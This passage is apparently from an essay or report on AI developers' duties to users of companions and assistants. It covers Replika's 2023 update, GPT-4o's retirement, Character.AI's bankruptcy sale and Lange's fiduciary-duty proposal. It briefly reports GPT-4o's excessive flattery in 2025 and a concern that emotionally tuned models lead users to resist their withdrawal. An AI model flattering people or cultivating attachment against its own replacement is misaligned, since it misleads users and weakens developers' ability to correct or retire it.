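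In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) measured how close users felt to their companions and how they reacted to the update. The 101 Reddit users they surveyed rated their Replika above a close friend but below a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction. These respondents were hardly typical, since they felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands.

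Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing various things for good. On a 100-point scale, they gave their Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. But they expected to be no more disappointed at losing Replika than at losing a favourite app or car. The mourning scores suggest that Replika was more to them than a useful product, though they don't show that users would feel betrayed.

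To study the real update, the researchers collected 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141. The share of posts containing phrases such as "I feel alone" or "I want to die" rose fivefold, from 0.13 per cent (4 posts) to 0.65 per cent (63 posts). Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Posts had not become more negative in the same weeks of 2022, nor did they after another Replika update in June 2023, so the removal of erotic role-play very probably caused most of the anger and sadness.

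The study is weaker evidence about mental illness, because unhappy users post more and nobody examined the people who wrote the posts. The researchers read 100 posts that seemed to concern serious problems such as depression. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika.

De Freitas and colleagues then ran two experiments in which users of various companion apps imagined an update and said how much they would mourn. The first had 320 participants and the second 302.

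| Imagined update | Experiment | Average mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | First | 8 |
| No change, with an option to go back | First | 16 |
| Companion turns cold | First | 51 |
| Companion turns cold, with an option to go back | First | 39 |
| No change | Second | 14 |
| Companion understands language better | Second | 21 |
| Companion can talk to thousands of users at once and love hundreds of them | Second | 40 |

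The option to return to the old version helped, but people still mourned more than if the company had not changed the companion. When nothing had changed, the same option made them slightly uneasy, perhaps because they wondered what the company was hiding. Even a clear improvement in the companion's language caused a little mourning. A developer can therefore upset attached users without doing anything most people would call wrong.

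Luka had a good reason to keep sexual content from children, and a regulator's deadline to meet. But it also took the feature from adults who had paid for it, some of them for lifetime subscriptions, and let them find out from their companions. Users described "sexual rejection" and "heartbreak", as if the companion had lost interest in them. A short message saying that Luka had switched the feature off would have told them who made the decision and spared them some of the humiliation.

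### The power to change a companion

Benjamin Lange, a philosopher in Munich, thinks Replika's design was wrong even before Luka changed it. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (Lange, 2026), he argues that companies should not design companions that invite the expectations of a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite those companions from outside.

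He begins with what friends take for granted. If a friend turns cold, you can ask her why and hold her responsible. Her employer can tell her how to behave at work, but nobody can rewrite her character or replace her with someone else while the friendship continues. A company can do both to an AI companion. It can change how the companion talks without anyone's agreement, and it can put a new model behind the same name and chat history. The user can reproach the companion for the change, but the company made the decision.

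Some human relationships look similar. Parents decide a nanny's hours and duties and can dismiss her, though the child is the one who bonds with her. Lange replies that parents control the nanny's job, not the nanny herself. They can ask her to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament, they have to hire someone else.

Suppose a financial adviser spends months winning a client's confidence, and she tells him about her fears and her family. He can't then dismiss her expectations by saying he never formally promised her anything. If his firm wrote the script he followed, the firm is responsible too, because it knew the script would make clients depend on him and profited when they did. Lange thinks a companion's developer is in the same position as the firm, because it designs the warmth and memory that make people rely on the companion.

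Lange thinks that even if the firm treated every client fairly and gave notice of every change, it would still be wrong to keep encouraging deep personal reliance that it had not arranged to honour, while free to reassign the adviser at any time. He calls this a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning there is a serious reason against it that other reasons can outweigh. The wrong doesn't require malice or harm. A company that could rewrite its companions but never did would still be raising expectations that its product could not support.

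Lange doesn't think it helps the company that users know they are talking to software, because a companion that remembers a user's troubles and asks about them will lead the user to expect constancy, whatever she believes about machines. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't help either, for the same reason that a line in the contract couldn't release the adviser from his obligations. Novelists also have complete power over characters whom readers love, but those characters don't ask readers about their day.

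His account fits Replika well. Luka sold vows and lifetime subscriptions, then used a power that neither limited. His account also explains why a user might feel she has nobody to be angry with.

But Lange probably overstates how separate the company is from the companion. He says users trust the companion, so an apology from the company would address them only as customers, and even restoring the old version is just another product decision. The Replika posts suggest people are more flexible than this. More than a third of the negative posts used words from a list that included "refund", "company" and "Luka", and the protests got the old version back within two months. People sometimes accept an apology from an institution, as a patient may accept one from a hospital after the surgeon has left. If companies can make commitments, as Bennett argues, Replika's users could blame the company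 that made those commitments.

Lange's practical proposals don't depend on this point. If a companion says "I'll always be here for you", its developer should be willing to keep that promise or stop the companion from making it. Before an update changes a companion's personality, developers should give users notice and time to decline it. They should also let users take their chat history elsewhere, and have someone independent of sales review changes to established companions.

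### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

OpenAI never marketed GPT-4o as a companion. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other since the original, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025 and, during the launch demonstration, asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy.

Some users grieved when OpenAI removed GPT-4o. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes one in Japan, in translation: "That bond is gone. I cried all morning." *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the Keep4o campaign to save the model and found signs of emotional attachment in 27 per cent. Other users had lost a work tool after spending months learning its quirks and building routines around its answers. One called its removal without notice "a huge blow to business". Both groups complained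 that OpenAI had given them no choice.

OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users, and Sam Altman promised "plenty of notice" if the company ever retired it (TechBriefly, 2026). On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later (OpenAI, 2026). Organisations with business and education plans could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page.

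Altman's promise of "plenty" of notice had given users something definite to expect, although the word is vague and people had known since the previous August that OpenAI wanted to move on from GPT-4o. Still, OpenAI's release notes show that in May 2026 the company gave 90 days' notice before retiring o3, a model few people used, and 30 days for GPT-4.5. It is hard to see why GPT-4o, whose first removal had caused an outcry, should get only 15 days.

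OpenAI said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model, and because they preferred its conversational style. It acknowledged that losing the model would "feel frustrating". When it retired o3 and GPT-4.5, it said they had limited use and it wanted to serve its newer models better, which was presumably part of its reason for retiring GPT-4o as well.

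Lange thinks OpenAI has a weaker form of Luka's obligations, because users turned its general assistant into a companion on their own. He thinks a developer that can foresee this and lets it continue can either design the assistant to back away from such relationships or accept some of the obligations that come with them.

The campaign to save GPT-4o continued after the model was withdrawn. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in October, in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), that supporters were still posting every day. GPT-4o may not have been the only model that users mourned. Blake's *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026) describes similar mourning in November for a model due to be replaced by GPT-6.2, a change one user called "painful".

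### Removing a system for its users' own good

OpenAI would have had some grounds for withdrawing GPT-4o if it had judged the model bad for the people who loved it, since the model became excessively flattering in April 2025. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that one researcher treated users' attachment itself as a safety concern, warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal.

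That concern can't settle the matter alone, because any protest would then count as evidence for the developer. If a woman said that GPT-4o helped her, her statement would count as a reason to take it away. But people also protest when a good doctor leaves. The developer would need other evidence of harm, such as heavy users sleeping less, dropping their friends or coming to believe false things.

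A later paper, *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026), discusses a developer that makes its assistant push back more often because it thinks this is better for users. The developer announces and explains the change in advance, and expects to lose business over it. Lange thinks the change still wrongs people who had set the assistant up to work in a particular way, because they signed up for that assistant and never authorised the developer to decide how they ought to live with it. He compares the developer to a trustee who invests a client's money competently but chooses the investments to suit her own ideology. Lange treats this as a failure of good faith, even if the developer is right about what is good for people.

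He makes exceptions for changes that the law requires, and for those that prevent abuse or protect children and third parties, provided that this is the developer's real reason. If the developer's only reason is that it thinks the change is good for the user, he wants a stronger justification and, if possible, a setting that lets the user choose.

A developer is more like a trustee when it changes an assistant than when it withdraws one. A trustee manages someone else's money, whereas OpenAI was deciding whether to keep supplying its own service. It may still owe users an explanation, and perhaps some help with the transition.

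Flattery is a harder case for Lange. In the same paper he argues that the assistant itself has to become more candid, because people who are warned about its flattery forget the warning or assume that a particular compliment is sincere. But a developer that makes this change is altering a system people are used to, partly for their own good, and some of them will hate the result. Lange could answer that users asked for honest advice, so removing the flattery gives them what they had authorised. That answer works for Joan, who wanted an opinion about her house, but it is less convincing for someone who knew GPT-4o overpraised her poems and liked it that way.

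A developer may sometimes remove a system for the good of the people who love it, if the developer has evidence that the system is seriously harming them in ways they can't easily see and tells them what it found. To justify withdrawing GPT-4o on those grounds, OpenAI would have had to present such evidence to the model's users. If it thought only that newer models were better company, it had much less reason to override users' wishes, though it might still have had ordinary commercial reasons to stop offering GPT-4o.

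The rest of OpenAI's conduct doesn't suggest that it was trying to rescue users from GPT-4o. It left the model open to outside programmers, who will have access until 14 January 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Anyone who could write a few lines of code could keep talking to it.

If a developer withdraws a model because it believes users have become dependent on it, it also has a reason to give them more than 15 days' notice. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) describes an analysis of Reddit posts around 30 disruptions to AI companions. Expressions of grief, anxiety and suicidal feeling rose immediately afterwards, and several reactions were worse where users had little help with the transition. This evidence again comes from posts, not diagnoses.

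### Whether a product can stay as it is

Developers can reply that no product can stay unchanged. They have to fix security flaws and obey new laws. Old models also take up computing power that newer ones could use, and a company that had to keep every version anybody loved would soon have many old models to maintain.

The reply is sound but incomplete, and Lange accepts most of it. He writes that developers may revise their systems and run them for profit, as long as they tell people about changes that matter. He objects to companies that suggest a relationship is permanent while keeping every right to end it. Luka could have addressed much of this objection by not selling lifetime subscriptions to an AI spouse.

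Some of GPT-4o's supporters want OpenAI to release the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In October 2026 one of them, who posts as BlueBeba, proposed that OpenAI do this under a suitable licence. 量子位 reports that he asked for neither the training data nor the methods, and compared this to keeping a finished dish without demanding the recipe. OpenAI wouldn't have to run the model any more. BlueBeba complained that the company considers GPT-4o too outdated to keep but too valuable to release.

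The proposal would remove the power that worries Lange, who says his objection doesn't apply to a companion whose behaviour its user controls on her own machine. But it would also prevent anyone else from correcting the model. If a released GPT-4o encouraged someone's delusions, OpenAI could not update it or switch it off, and copies would stay in circulation whatever a court decided. Few lonely people could run such a model at home, so most would depend on a new company to host it, and that company could change it as it liked.

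A more modest arrangement would help most users nearly as much. The developer could say at the start how long it expects to keep a system running, give at least 90 days' notice before shutting it down, and let people export their conversations. Joan would still lose the old assistant eventually, but she would have time to finish what she was doing with it. She might also confide in it a little less if she knew when it would close, and a company that earns money for each minute of use may not want that.

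### The sale of Character.AI

A company that intends to keep a companion running for years can also go bankrupt. Character.AI's users talked to characters that served as friends, therapists and romantic partners. One user, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a breakdown closely tied to a sexual and romantic relationship with a character. His death led to a wrongful-death suit. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several suits over teenagers' self-harm and suicide in 2026. Because those suits were settled, no court decided whether the company was to blame.

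On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy protection, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and it put nearly everything it had up for sale, including its users' accounts and chats. State attorneys general say the accounts include more than 21 million American ones, 2.1 million of which belong to minors.

That same month 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for anyone who acquired the platform and its users' data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the judge said he would overrule objections to the auction rules, and approved the rules on 4 November. The standard contract for buyers of the app, which the company filed the next day, contained none of the nine conditions. Rijo points out that the judge could still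 protect users' data in the order approving the sale.

The opening bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company one day old. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale, arguing that the buyer should remain bound by Character.AI's original privacy commitments and be barred from reselling people's conversations. The following week, the judge approved the opening bid on condition that Character.AI name the backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

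On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction. Reported prices vary because they include different things. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the winning bid rose from $10 million to $24.7 million in cash, and that other benefits brought it to more than $32 million. Disney is separately paying $20 million to license some of the technology, but not the app or the chats.

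In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company denied that it was selling to "a data buyer". It said that user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their characters and chat histories, and that no under-18's account would go to the new owner. (A teenager who had given a false age might still count as an adult.) The judge had not yet approved either deal on 6 December (Faisal, 2026, *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*). He was due to hear them on 7 and 8 December, and the company hoped to complete them by the end of the month.

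### What becomes of a confidence

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, said that children and families "never imagined those conversations could be auctioned off to the highest bidder". He is probably right that they never imagined it, but Character.AI's terms gave it permanent and irrevocable rights over what users wrote, even after they deleted their accounts, according to a study that Lange cites. Despite those terms, a character that plays a therapist invites people to talk as they would to a therapist.

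When a doctor sells her practice, the patients' records usually pass to her successor. Few patients regard this as a betrayal, because the new doctor has the same duty of confidence and patients can take their records elsewhere. The attorneys general want something like these protections for Character.AI's users. Without them, a new owner would receive what users had confided and could argue that it wasn't bound by the company's earlier promises.

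On Bennett's account, trust in a company can survive a complete change of staff because the organisation and its commitments remain. In a sale like this one, the organisation itself disappears. Its successor says it is committed to high standards of privacy and safety, and may mean it, but it did not exist when people wrote most of those messages, so they can't have trusted it. If it misuses the power that their trust gave to Character.AI, it still commits a breach of trust against them.

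Deleting everything would protect people's secrets but destroy their companions. Replika's users were distraught when their companions' manner changed, and some of Character.AI's adult users would surely rather have their chats pass to a stranger than lose them. Others would want their chats deleted. The company could ask each adult user which they prefer before the sale closes, and delete, or at least seal, the chats of anyone who doesn't reply.

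A bankrupt company has little reason to offer this, because its creditors want the best price and a platform with fewer accounts may sell for less. It would be better for a company to promise users when they sign up, while it is still solvent, that nobody will sell their conversations without asking them. Joan could then say yes or no, but nobody would ask her son, even though much of her chats is about his debts.

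## The proposal that developers owe users fiduciary duties

The buyer of a companion app may owe its users only what the contracts and the court require, whereas a doctor who takes over a practice owes its patients more. Some legal scholars and philosophers would add to the buyer's duties by treating technology companies, including AI developers, as fiduciaries.

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor, must act in the interest of a person who depends on her judgment. Boine (2023), in *Fiduciary Principles in AI*, quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on what such relationships have in common. The fiduciary offers a service that usually requires expertise, and she can't perform it unless the other person entrusts her with property or power. This exposes him to risk, and monitoring her would be too burdensome for him.

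Suppose a trustee manages $200,000 for a boy and invests $50,000 of it in a bakery that she partly owns. The boy's stake grows to $65,000. She has still breached her duty, and the law can make her give up what she earned from the deal. Lange, who uses a similar example in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, explains that the wrong lies in the basis of her decision, whatever its result. Because she stood to gain from choosing the bakery, the boy can't know whether she would have chosen it for his sake alone, and under a strict rule he doesn't have to prove that she wouldn't have.

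### Information fiduciaries and their critics

According to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, Ian Kerr suggested in 2001 that some online services already stood in a fiduciary relationship to their users. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School popularized the idea. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment*, Balkin (2016) argued that companies such as Facebook and Google should owe duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty to the people whose data they hold. He hoped this would also allow privacy laws to survive free-speech challenges under the US Constitution, since the law already limits what doctors may reveal about their patients.

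A duty of loyalty can cover conduct that a duty to avoid injury does not. Boine repeats an example from Woodrow Hartzog and Neil Richards about the American retailer Target, whose data scientists could tell which customers were pregnant. The customers disliked getting coupons that revealed this, so Target hid the baby coupons among others for wine glasses and lawn mower blades. This was legal and injured nobody, but Target was using what it knew about these women to influence them without their noticing.

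The proposal soon gained powerful supporters. In 2016 Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain suggested a "grand bargain" in which companies could volunteer to become information fiduciaries and, in exchange, a federal law would exempt them from many state and local privacy rules. In December 2018 more than a dozen Democratic senators introduced a bill based on Balkin's idea, and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, sounded supportive.

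Khan and Pozen (2019) made the main case against the proposal in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries*. They first object that the directors of a company like Facebook already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders, and what is good for users is often bad for shareholders. As long as only advertisers pay, the company has little reason to put users first. In *Symposium*, a short summary of their argument, they also question the comparison between such companies and doctors. A doctor needs sensitive information to treat a patient, but a social network can pass on messages without tracking people across the internet. Patients also know roughly what they are agreeing to, whereas surveys suggested that over two thirds of Facebook's users didn't know it collected data to classify their interests and traits.

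They also doubted that the new duties would achieve much. Pozen told Andy Fitch in an interview that American law already forbids unfair and deceptive business practices, and that reformers should make sure regulators enforce those laws. The grand bargain would instead have pushed aside the states, whose attorneys general had done much of the enforcement. A fiduciary duty owed to each of a billion users is also hard for any one of them to enforce.

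Third, they worry that the label could displace stronger rules. Legislators who have declared a company to be its users' loyal steward may find it awkward to break the company up. Pozen would rather compare the big platforms to public infrastructure and their accumulated data to pollution, which suggests taxes on collecting data and liability for data "spills".

In *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, Tuch (2021) answers the first objection. Company law requires directors to keep the company within the law, so if the law gave users fiduciary rights, directors would have to respect them even at some cost to shareholders. The asset manager BlackRock, for example, managed $8.68 trillion for its customers in 2020 and often owed them fiduciary duties, even though its directors answered to its shareholders. Tuch sees a strong temptation to exploit customers as a reason to impose such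 duties, not an obstacle to them. He grants that strict duties might reduce technology companies' income, and thinks this could be good.

Tuch seems to be right about the law, but his comparison doesn't fully answer the objection. An asset manager usually charges a percentage of the client's money, so both gain when the investments do well. A company that earns money for each minute of use has no such link to Joan's interests, and a duty of loyalty would conflict with its income every day.

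Users' interests can also conflict with one another. The LPE Project's *When All You Have Is a Fiduciary* asks whether YouTube should be loyal to the people who make videos, who want their work to stay up, or to viewers who want protection from some of it. If YouTube has to balance the two groups' interests, it is not really a fiduciary to either.

AI assistants fit the fiduciary model better than social networks do. An assistant gives individual advice, as a lawyer does, and it can't help a user with her son's debts unless she tells it about them. Many users also pay for their assistant. Within a single conversation, an assistant usually has only one person's interests to serve, although a change to the model may suit some users and hurt others.

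### Lange's argument

Lange applies fiduciary duties to a narrower group of companies than Balkin did, namely developers that host and maintain assistants people use over long periods. He presents the duties as moral obligations that should shape how developers organise themselves, and leaves others to decide what users should be able to sue for.

He argues that developers have continuing discretion over things that matter a great deal to users, including their mental health, time and ability to make decisions. Users are vulnerable to how developers use this discretion. Joan can change her settings, say less or leave, but none of this protects her from training decisions she never hears about, and she has no comparable power over the company. She also comes to rely on the developer over time. Each month of use adds to what the assistant knows about her and what she would lose by leaving,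 and the company designed the assistant to work that way.

Someone with these features is a fiduciary only if there is also an undertaking, meaning an express or implied commitment to act in another person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. An employer, for example, has a good deal of discretion over a worker's life but needn't run the business for her benefit. A trustee gives an undertaking by accepting the post. In other cases the law looks at how the relationship works in practice, and Lange thinks developers are one of these cases.

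On his account, a developer makes its undertaking through design. By building an assistant that seems attentive, constant and concerned for the user, it invites her to rely on the company's judgment. A disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel the undertaking, because fiduciary law generally disregards such disclaimers.

Lange judges the strength of a developer's undertaking by what the system is for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long the developer expects them to keep using it. Once a system crosses the threshold for fiduciary duties, all of them apply, though they are more demanding for a companion app than for an office assistant. Joan's general-purpose assistant crosses the threshold easily, because she has used it for months and told it a great deal.

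### What the four duties require

Lange lists four duties and matches each to a risk that users face.

| Duty | Risk to the user | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Replies serve the developer's interest in keeping her | Separate the staff who answer for engagement from those who shape the assistant; have independent reviewers check the training; record the reasons for decisions and who is responsible |
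| Care | Harm builds up too slowly for her to notice | Look for harmful patterns across many users; follow a written plan when one appears; let outsiders check claims that monitoring costs too much |
| Candour | The relationship is not what it seems, or changes without her knowledge | Make only promises the developer can keep; announce and explain changes in advance; let her take her history with her and give her time to leave |
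| Good faith | The developer changes the system for reasons she never authorised | Review and record the reasons for major changes; offer a setting where possible; involve users where feasible |

A duty of loyalty lets developers make a profit, but it forbids them to put their interest in keeping users ahead of the users' own interests. Lange separates three kinds of measurement that a developer might train on. A developer that asks Joan a month later whether the letter to the creditors worked is measuring a benefit to her, and loyalty requires it to train on her answer. A thumbs-up shows only that she was satisfied. Trusting it too much is at first a failure of competence, and OpenAI's account of its flattering update in April 2025 describes this kind of failure. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows that the signal is misleading and doesn't correct it because doing so would reduce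 use. The third measurement, whether Joan came back the next day, is different because the company earns money directly from her return.

A developer that trains its model on whether Joan comes back has a conflict of interest every night, including the night when an extra twenty minutes with the model saved her son a penalty. Like a trustee with a conflict of interest, the developer is in breach even if things turn out well, so Joan doesn't need to show that any particular reply was bad for her.

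Fiduciary law requires a fiduciary to eliminate a conflict of interest if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't affect her judgment, and if that is also impossible, she must stop the conflicted activity. A bank might neutralise a conflict by keeping its advisers from learning which funds pay it a commission. Lange doubts that neutralising a conflict works for AI assistants. If training rewards replies that bring people back, the company's interest is built into the model that gives the advice, and separating the sales team from the rest of the company doesn't remove it.

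Separate teams and outside reviews would neutralise the conflict of interest only if engineers found a way to keep engagement out of training. Otherwise the activity must stop, and "the activity" presumably means training on engagement, since the assistant could continue without it. Dropping this signal might reduce a company's income, but it is a much smaller demand than closing the service.

*Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) relies more on disclosure. An assistant whose maker took money from payday lenders would have to say so when a user asked about business loans. If a user asked about Elon Musk, Grok could remind them that he owns it. If a conflict of interest were serious enough, the assistant could refuse to answer. These disclosures would be useful, but the book-buying experiment suggests that they would do little to counter a bias that runs through the whole answer.

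The duty of care includes a duty to look for harm to users. Someone who becomes a little more isolated each week won't notice it by reading her chats one at a time, but the developer could see the pattern across thousands of users. A developer that could look for such patterns and doesn't breaches its duty, even if nobody could have prevented the harm. The duty has reasonable limits, but Lange doesn't want the developer to set them alone. If it says monitoring is too expensive, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should be able to examine its costs and publish what they find.

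The duty of candour applies from the start of a relationship. A developer breaches it by letting an AI companion make promises that the company won't honour, or by changing the companion without notice, as Luka did with Replika in 2023.

### An update for users' own good

Lange's case of an assistant updated to push back more often for its users' own good shows what good faith adds to the other duties. Suppose Joan had told her assistant to draft letters to her son's creditors without comment. After the update, it asks each time whether she should be paying his debts.

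The company hasn't been disloyal, because it expects the change to lose it business. It has been candid, because it gave notice and explained its reasons. It hasn't breached its duty of care, at least as Lange sets up the case, because there is no sign that the old version was harming anyone or that the new one will.

Joan's remaining complaint is about the company's reasons for acting. The duty of good faith limits the purposes for which fiduciaries may use their power, and Joan never asked the company to decide how a mother should treat her son. On Lange's view, the company therefore breached only this duty.

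The conclusion would change if the company had found that people in Joan's position were giving away money they needed for rent. Its duty of care would then have required it to act.

Someone who signs up the day after the update has no complaint, because Lange lets developers design a new assistant more or less as they like. Joan's case is different, even though she gets the same questions about the same debts, because she had arranged her affairs around how the assistant worked before the update.

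Imposing a view of the good life is harder to distinguish from improving a product. A developer that makes its assistant better at arithmetic also thinks this is good for people. Lange could answer that the change serves a purpose users already had, since they wanted correct sums. Joan's purposes are more mixed, since she wanted her letters drafted without comment but had also asked for honest advice about the house. Unless the company gives her a setting to turn the questions off, it has probably wronged her, though less seriously than if it had kept her awake to make money.

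### Whether a friendly manner is an undertaking

Lange's argument depends entirely on the undertaking, and a sceptic may doubt that there is one. A hotel receptionist can be warm and attentive and remember a guest's name for years without having undertaken to tell her about a cheaper hotel across the road. If warmth created fiduciary duties, the staff of any good service business would owe them to their customers.

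Erickson discusses the related objection that a tool can't owe anyone loyalty. The answer is that the duties fall on the companies that make and deploy the assistant, and that a hammer, unlike the assistant, doesn't offer guidance on every part of a person's life or adapt to her psychology. This addresses the objection about tools, but it doesn't apply to the waiter, who is a person and can have duties.

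But the waiter doesn't ask about a diner's debts or advise her on selling her house. What an assistant does is better evidence of a fiduciary undertaking than its tone. When Joan asks whether to sell and the assistant tells her to wait until spring, she can reasonably assume the advice is meant to be good for her, because otherwise she would have no reason to ask. The same is true of a system that invites users to confide in it. One companion in the interviews by Chen and Hiniker told its user, "I'm here to listen and support you", which is nearly an express undertaking.

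On this view, a friendly manner is evidence of an undertaking but doesn't create one. The developer of a cheerful translation app owes users accurate translations and little else, while the developer of a curt assistant that advised Joan about her house for months would owe her loyalty. Lange and Erickson give more weight to how human and caring the system seems. That could let a developer reduce its duties by making its assistant colder while leaving the advice as biased as before.

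Lange's threshold is hard to apply in practice because people come to rely on an assistant gradually. A man who starts by asking for recipes may be asking about his divorce a year later, and nobody could say on which day the company became his fiduciary. Lange's factors help because they mostly concern what the company built the system to do, which it knows in advance. The law could also impose a weaker duty on services near the threshold. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, suggest that a duty of loyalty can be substantive while demanding less than a full fiduciary obligation.

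### Watching users in order to protect them

If a developer has to notice that Joan is becoming isolated, it has to observe her, or at least people like her. Lange admits that this obligation gives the developer more power over users. He says that a developer may choose a design that keeps it from reading chats if it does so to protect privacy. If it chose the same design to avoid discovering harm, it would be evading its duty. But a company can easily have both reasons, and the second is unlikely to appear in its records.

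Balkin's list of duties included confidentiality, which is missing from Lange's four. Doctors learn a lot about their patients because care requires it, and a duty of confidentiality limits what they may do with that knowledge. Lange says only that the duty of care will have to take account of privacy and consent, and leaves the details open. Adding confidentiality to his list would help, because a developer could then study late-night use to find out whether it harms people but couldn't use the results to choose ads or lengthen conversations.

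Much of the monitoring doesn't require anyone to read Joan's chats. A company can use figures from many users, without their names, to learn whether long sessions after midnight tend to come before signs of distress. It could also study volunteers, although the loneliest users might not volunteer. Monitoring conflicts more with privacy when a pattern suggests that one person is in danger. Lange wants written procedures for deciding when to intervene, like those doctors have. But Joan might stop mentioning bad nights if she knew that a stranger might read her chats after one.

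### Models that nobody hosts

Lange doesn't say who owes fiduciary duties to users of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but his principle that duties follow control answers part of the question. If a small company builds and hosts a companion app on such a model, it controls updates and monitoring, so it owes users the corresponding duties. The original developer, which chose how to train the model, would share the blame if it had trained the model to cling to people, but it can't monitor or notify users it doesn't know about.

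Suppose Joan's son installs an open-weight model on her laptop and writes its standing instructions. He has some of the discretion the company had, and he has a conflict of interest, since he gains if she sells the house to pay his debts. If she runs the model by herself, nobody has a duty to notice that she is unwell.

A developer might even publish a model's weights to escape the duties. Few companies would do this with a popular assistant, because they would lose control of the model and much of the income from hosting it. A company that wants to get rid of an old AI companion is more likely to do it.

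### A duty of care without the rest

Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, base a developer's duties on users' dependence, even if the developer has given no undertaking. Their example is a blind or partially sighted woman who uses an AI assistant to find her way around a city. Because it works well, she doesn't register for a healthcare programme that offers the same help. If the developer then withdraws the assistant, she has no help from either source. The developer may never have meant to make her dependent, and it risks little by withdrawing the assistant.

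They argue that the reasons behind the professional duties of doctors and therapists plausibly apply to such a developer, though they don't claim it has all the same obligations. At the least, it should take steps to limit the harm if the service has to end. It should ask users what they need, and work with experts where it lacks the competence to provide it. If it can't get that competence, it shouldn't build the product.

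This duty is easier to establish than Lange's because it does not depend on what an assistant's manner implied. It therefore also covers users who became attached to a general assistant that never invited attachment. A regulator could check whether a company had a plan for closing a service much more easily than it could examine the company's motives.

The duty of care covers less, however. If an estate agent pays the developer for sending him Joan, and then sells her house at an excellent price, the developer has met her needs and harmed nobody, so the payment breaches only the duty of loyalty. The duty of care also does not explain by itself what is wrong with the update that questioned her about her son, if the questions were good for her. Manzini and colleagues have a separate principle of autonomy, and they warn against assistants that make paternalistic decisions for people. Adding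 that principle and a rule about conflicts of interest to the duty of care brings their position close to Lange's.

### Contract and informed choice

Many economists and lawyers would prefer to leave the matter to contract. A company says what its assistant does and how the company earns money, and users decide whether they want the assistant. If someone would rather use a free service that tries to keep them talking than pay for one that doesn't, nobody should stop them. This approach respects users' judgment and lets companies try arrangements that a strict duty of loyalty might forbid.

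But choosing requires information, and she would have to get most of it from a document that hardly anyone reads. Manzini and colleagues add that people accepting the terms can't foresee everything they will use an assistant for. Joan, for example, may have signed up for help with a tax form. She also can't check whether the company keeps its promises, which is the problem that fiduciary duties were created to address.

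Boine discusses one way to improve the contract with users, Ryan Calo's suggestion that companies offer a paid version so that they can afford to be loyal to their customers. Boine replies that this protects people only if they understand how the free version makes money, and if the person who uses the system also pays for it. Ruth's case doesn't meet the second condition, because the care home pays for the seal.

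Fiduciary duty differs less from contract than it appears to, because a person can release a fiduciary from part of its duty by agreeing with full knowledge. Under an ordinary contract, the developer may do whatever the terms allow, and the user has to find the clause and object. A fiduciary has to explain the conflict of interest and get the user's agreement first. Suppose a developer wants to recommend agents who pay it. Both systems would allow the payments if the developer explained them and the user agreed, but only the contract might allow them if the developer never asked.

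Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in 1993 that fiduciary duties are contract terms that people would have agreed on if they had bargained over them. Lange doesn't try to settle whether they were right. Even on their view, a developer that had never discussed the point with Joan would have to ask what she would have accepted, and she would hardly have accepted a term that let it keep her up past her bedtime.

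None of this helps Ruth much, because she can't make an informed choice and Lange limits his argument to voluntary users, leaving institutions and dependent users for later work. But fiduciary law has long dealt with people in her position. A guardian owes loyalty to someone who may never have chosen him and may not understand what he does. If the maker of the seal keeps control of what the seal records, the case for requiring the maker to show Ruth the same loyalty is at least as strong as the case for Joan.

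## What laws require and what developers promise

The main laws on AI assistants and companions ban some harmful manipulation, require companies to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot, and protect children much more than adults. None of them makes a developer its users' fiduciary. Developers have also published rules for how their models should treat people. These rules offer users more than the law does, but users can do little if a company breaks or changes them.

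### The European ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. It binds companies that put an AI system on the EU market, including foreign ones, and organisations that use one in the EU. The main ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. It applies only if someone then makes a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

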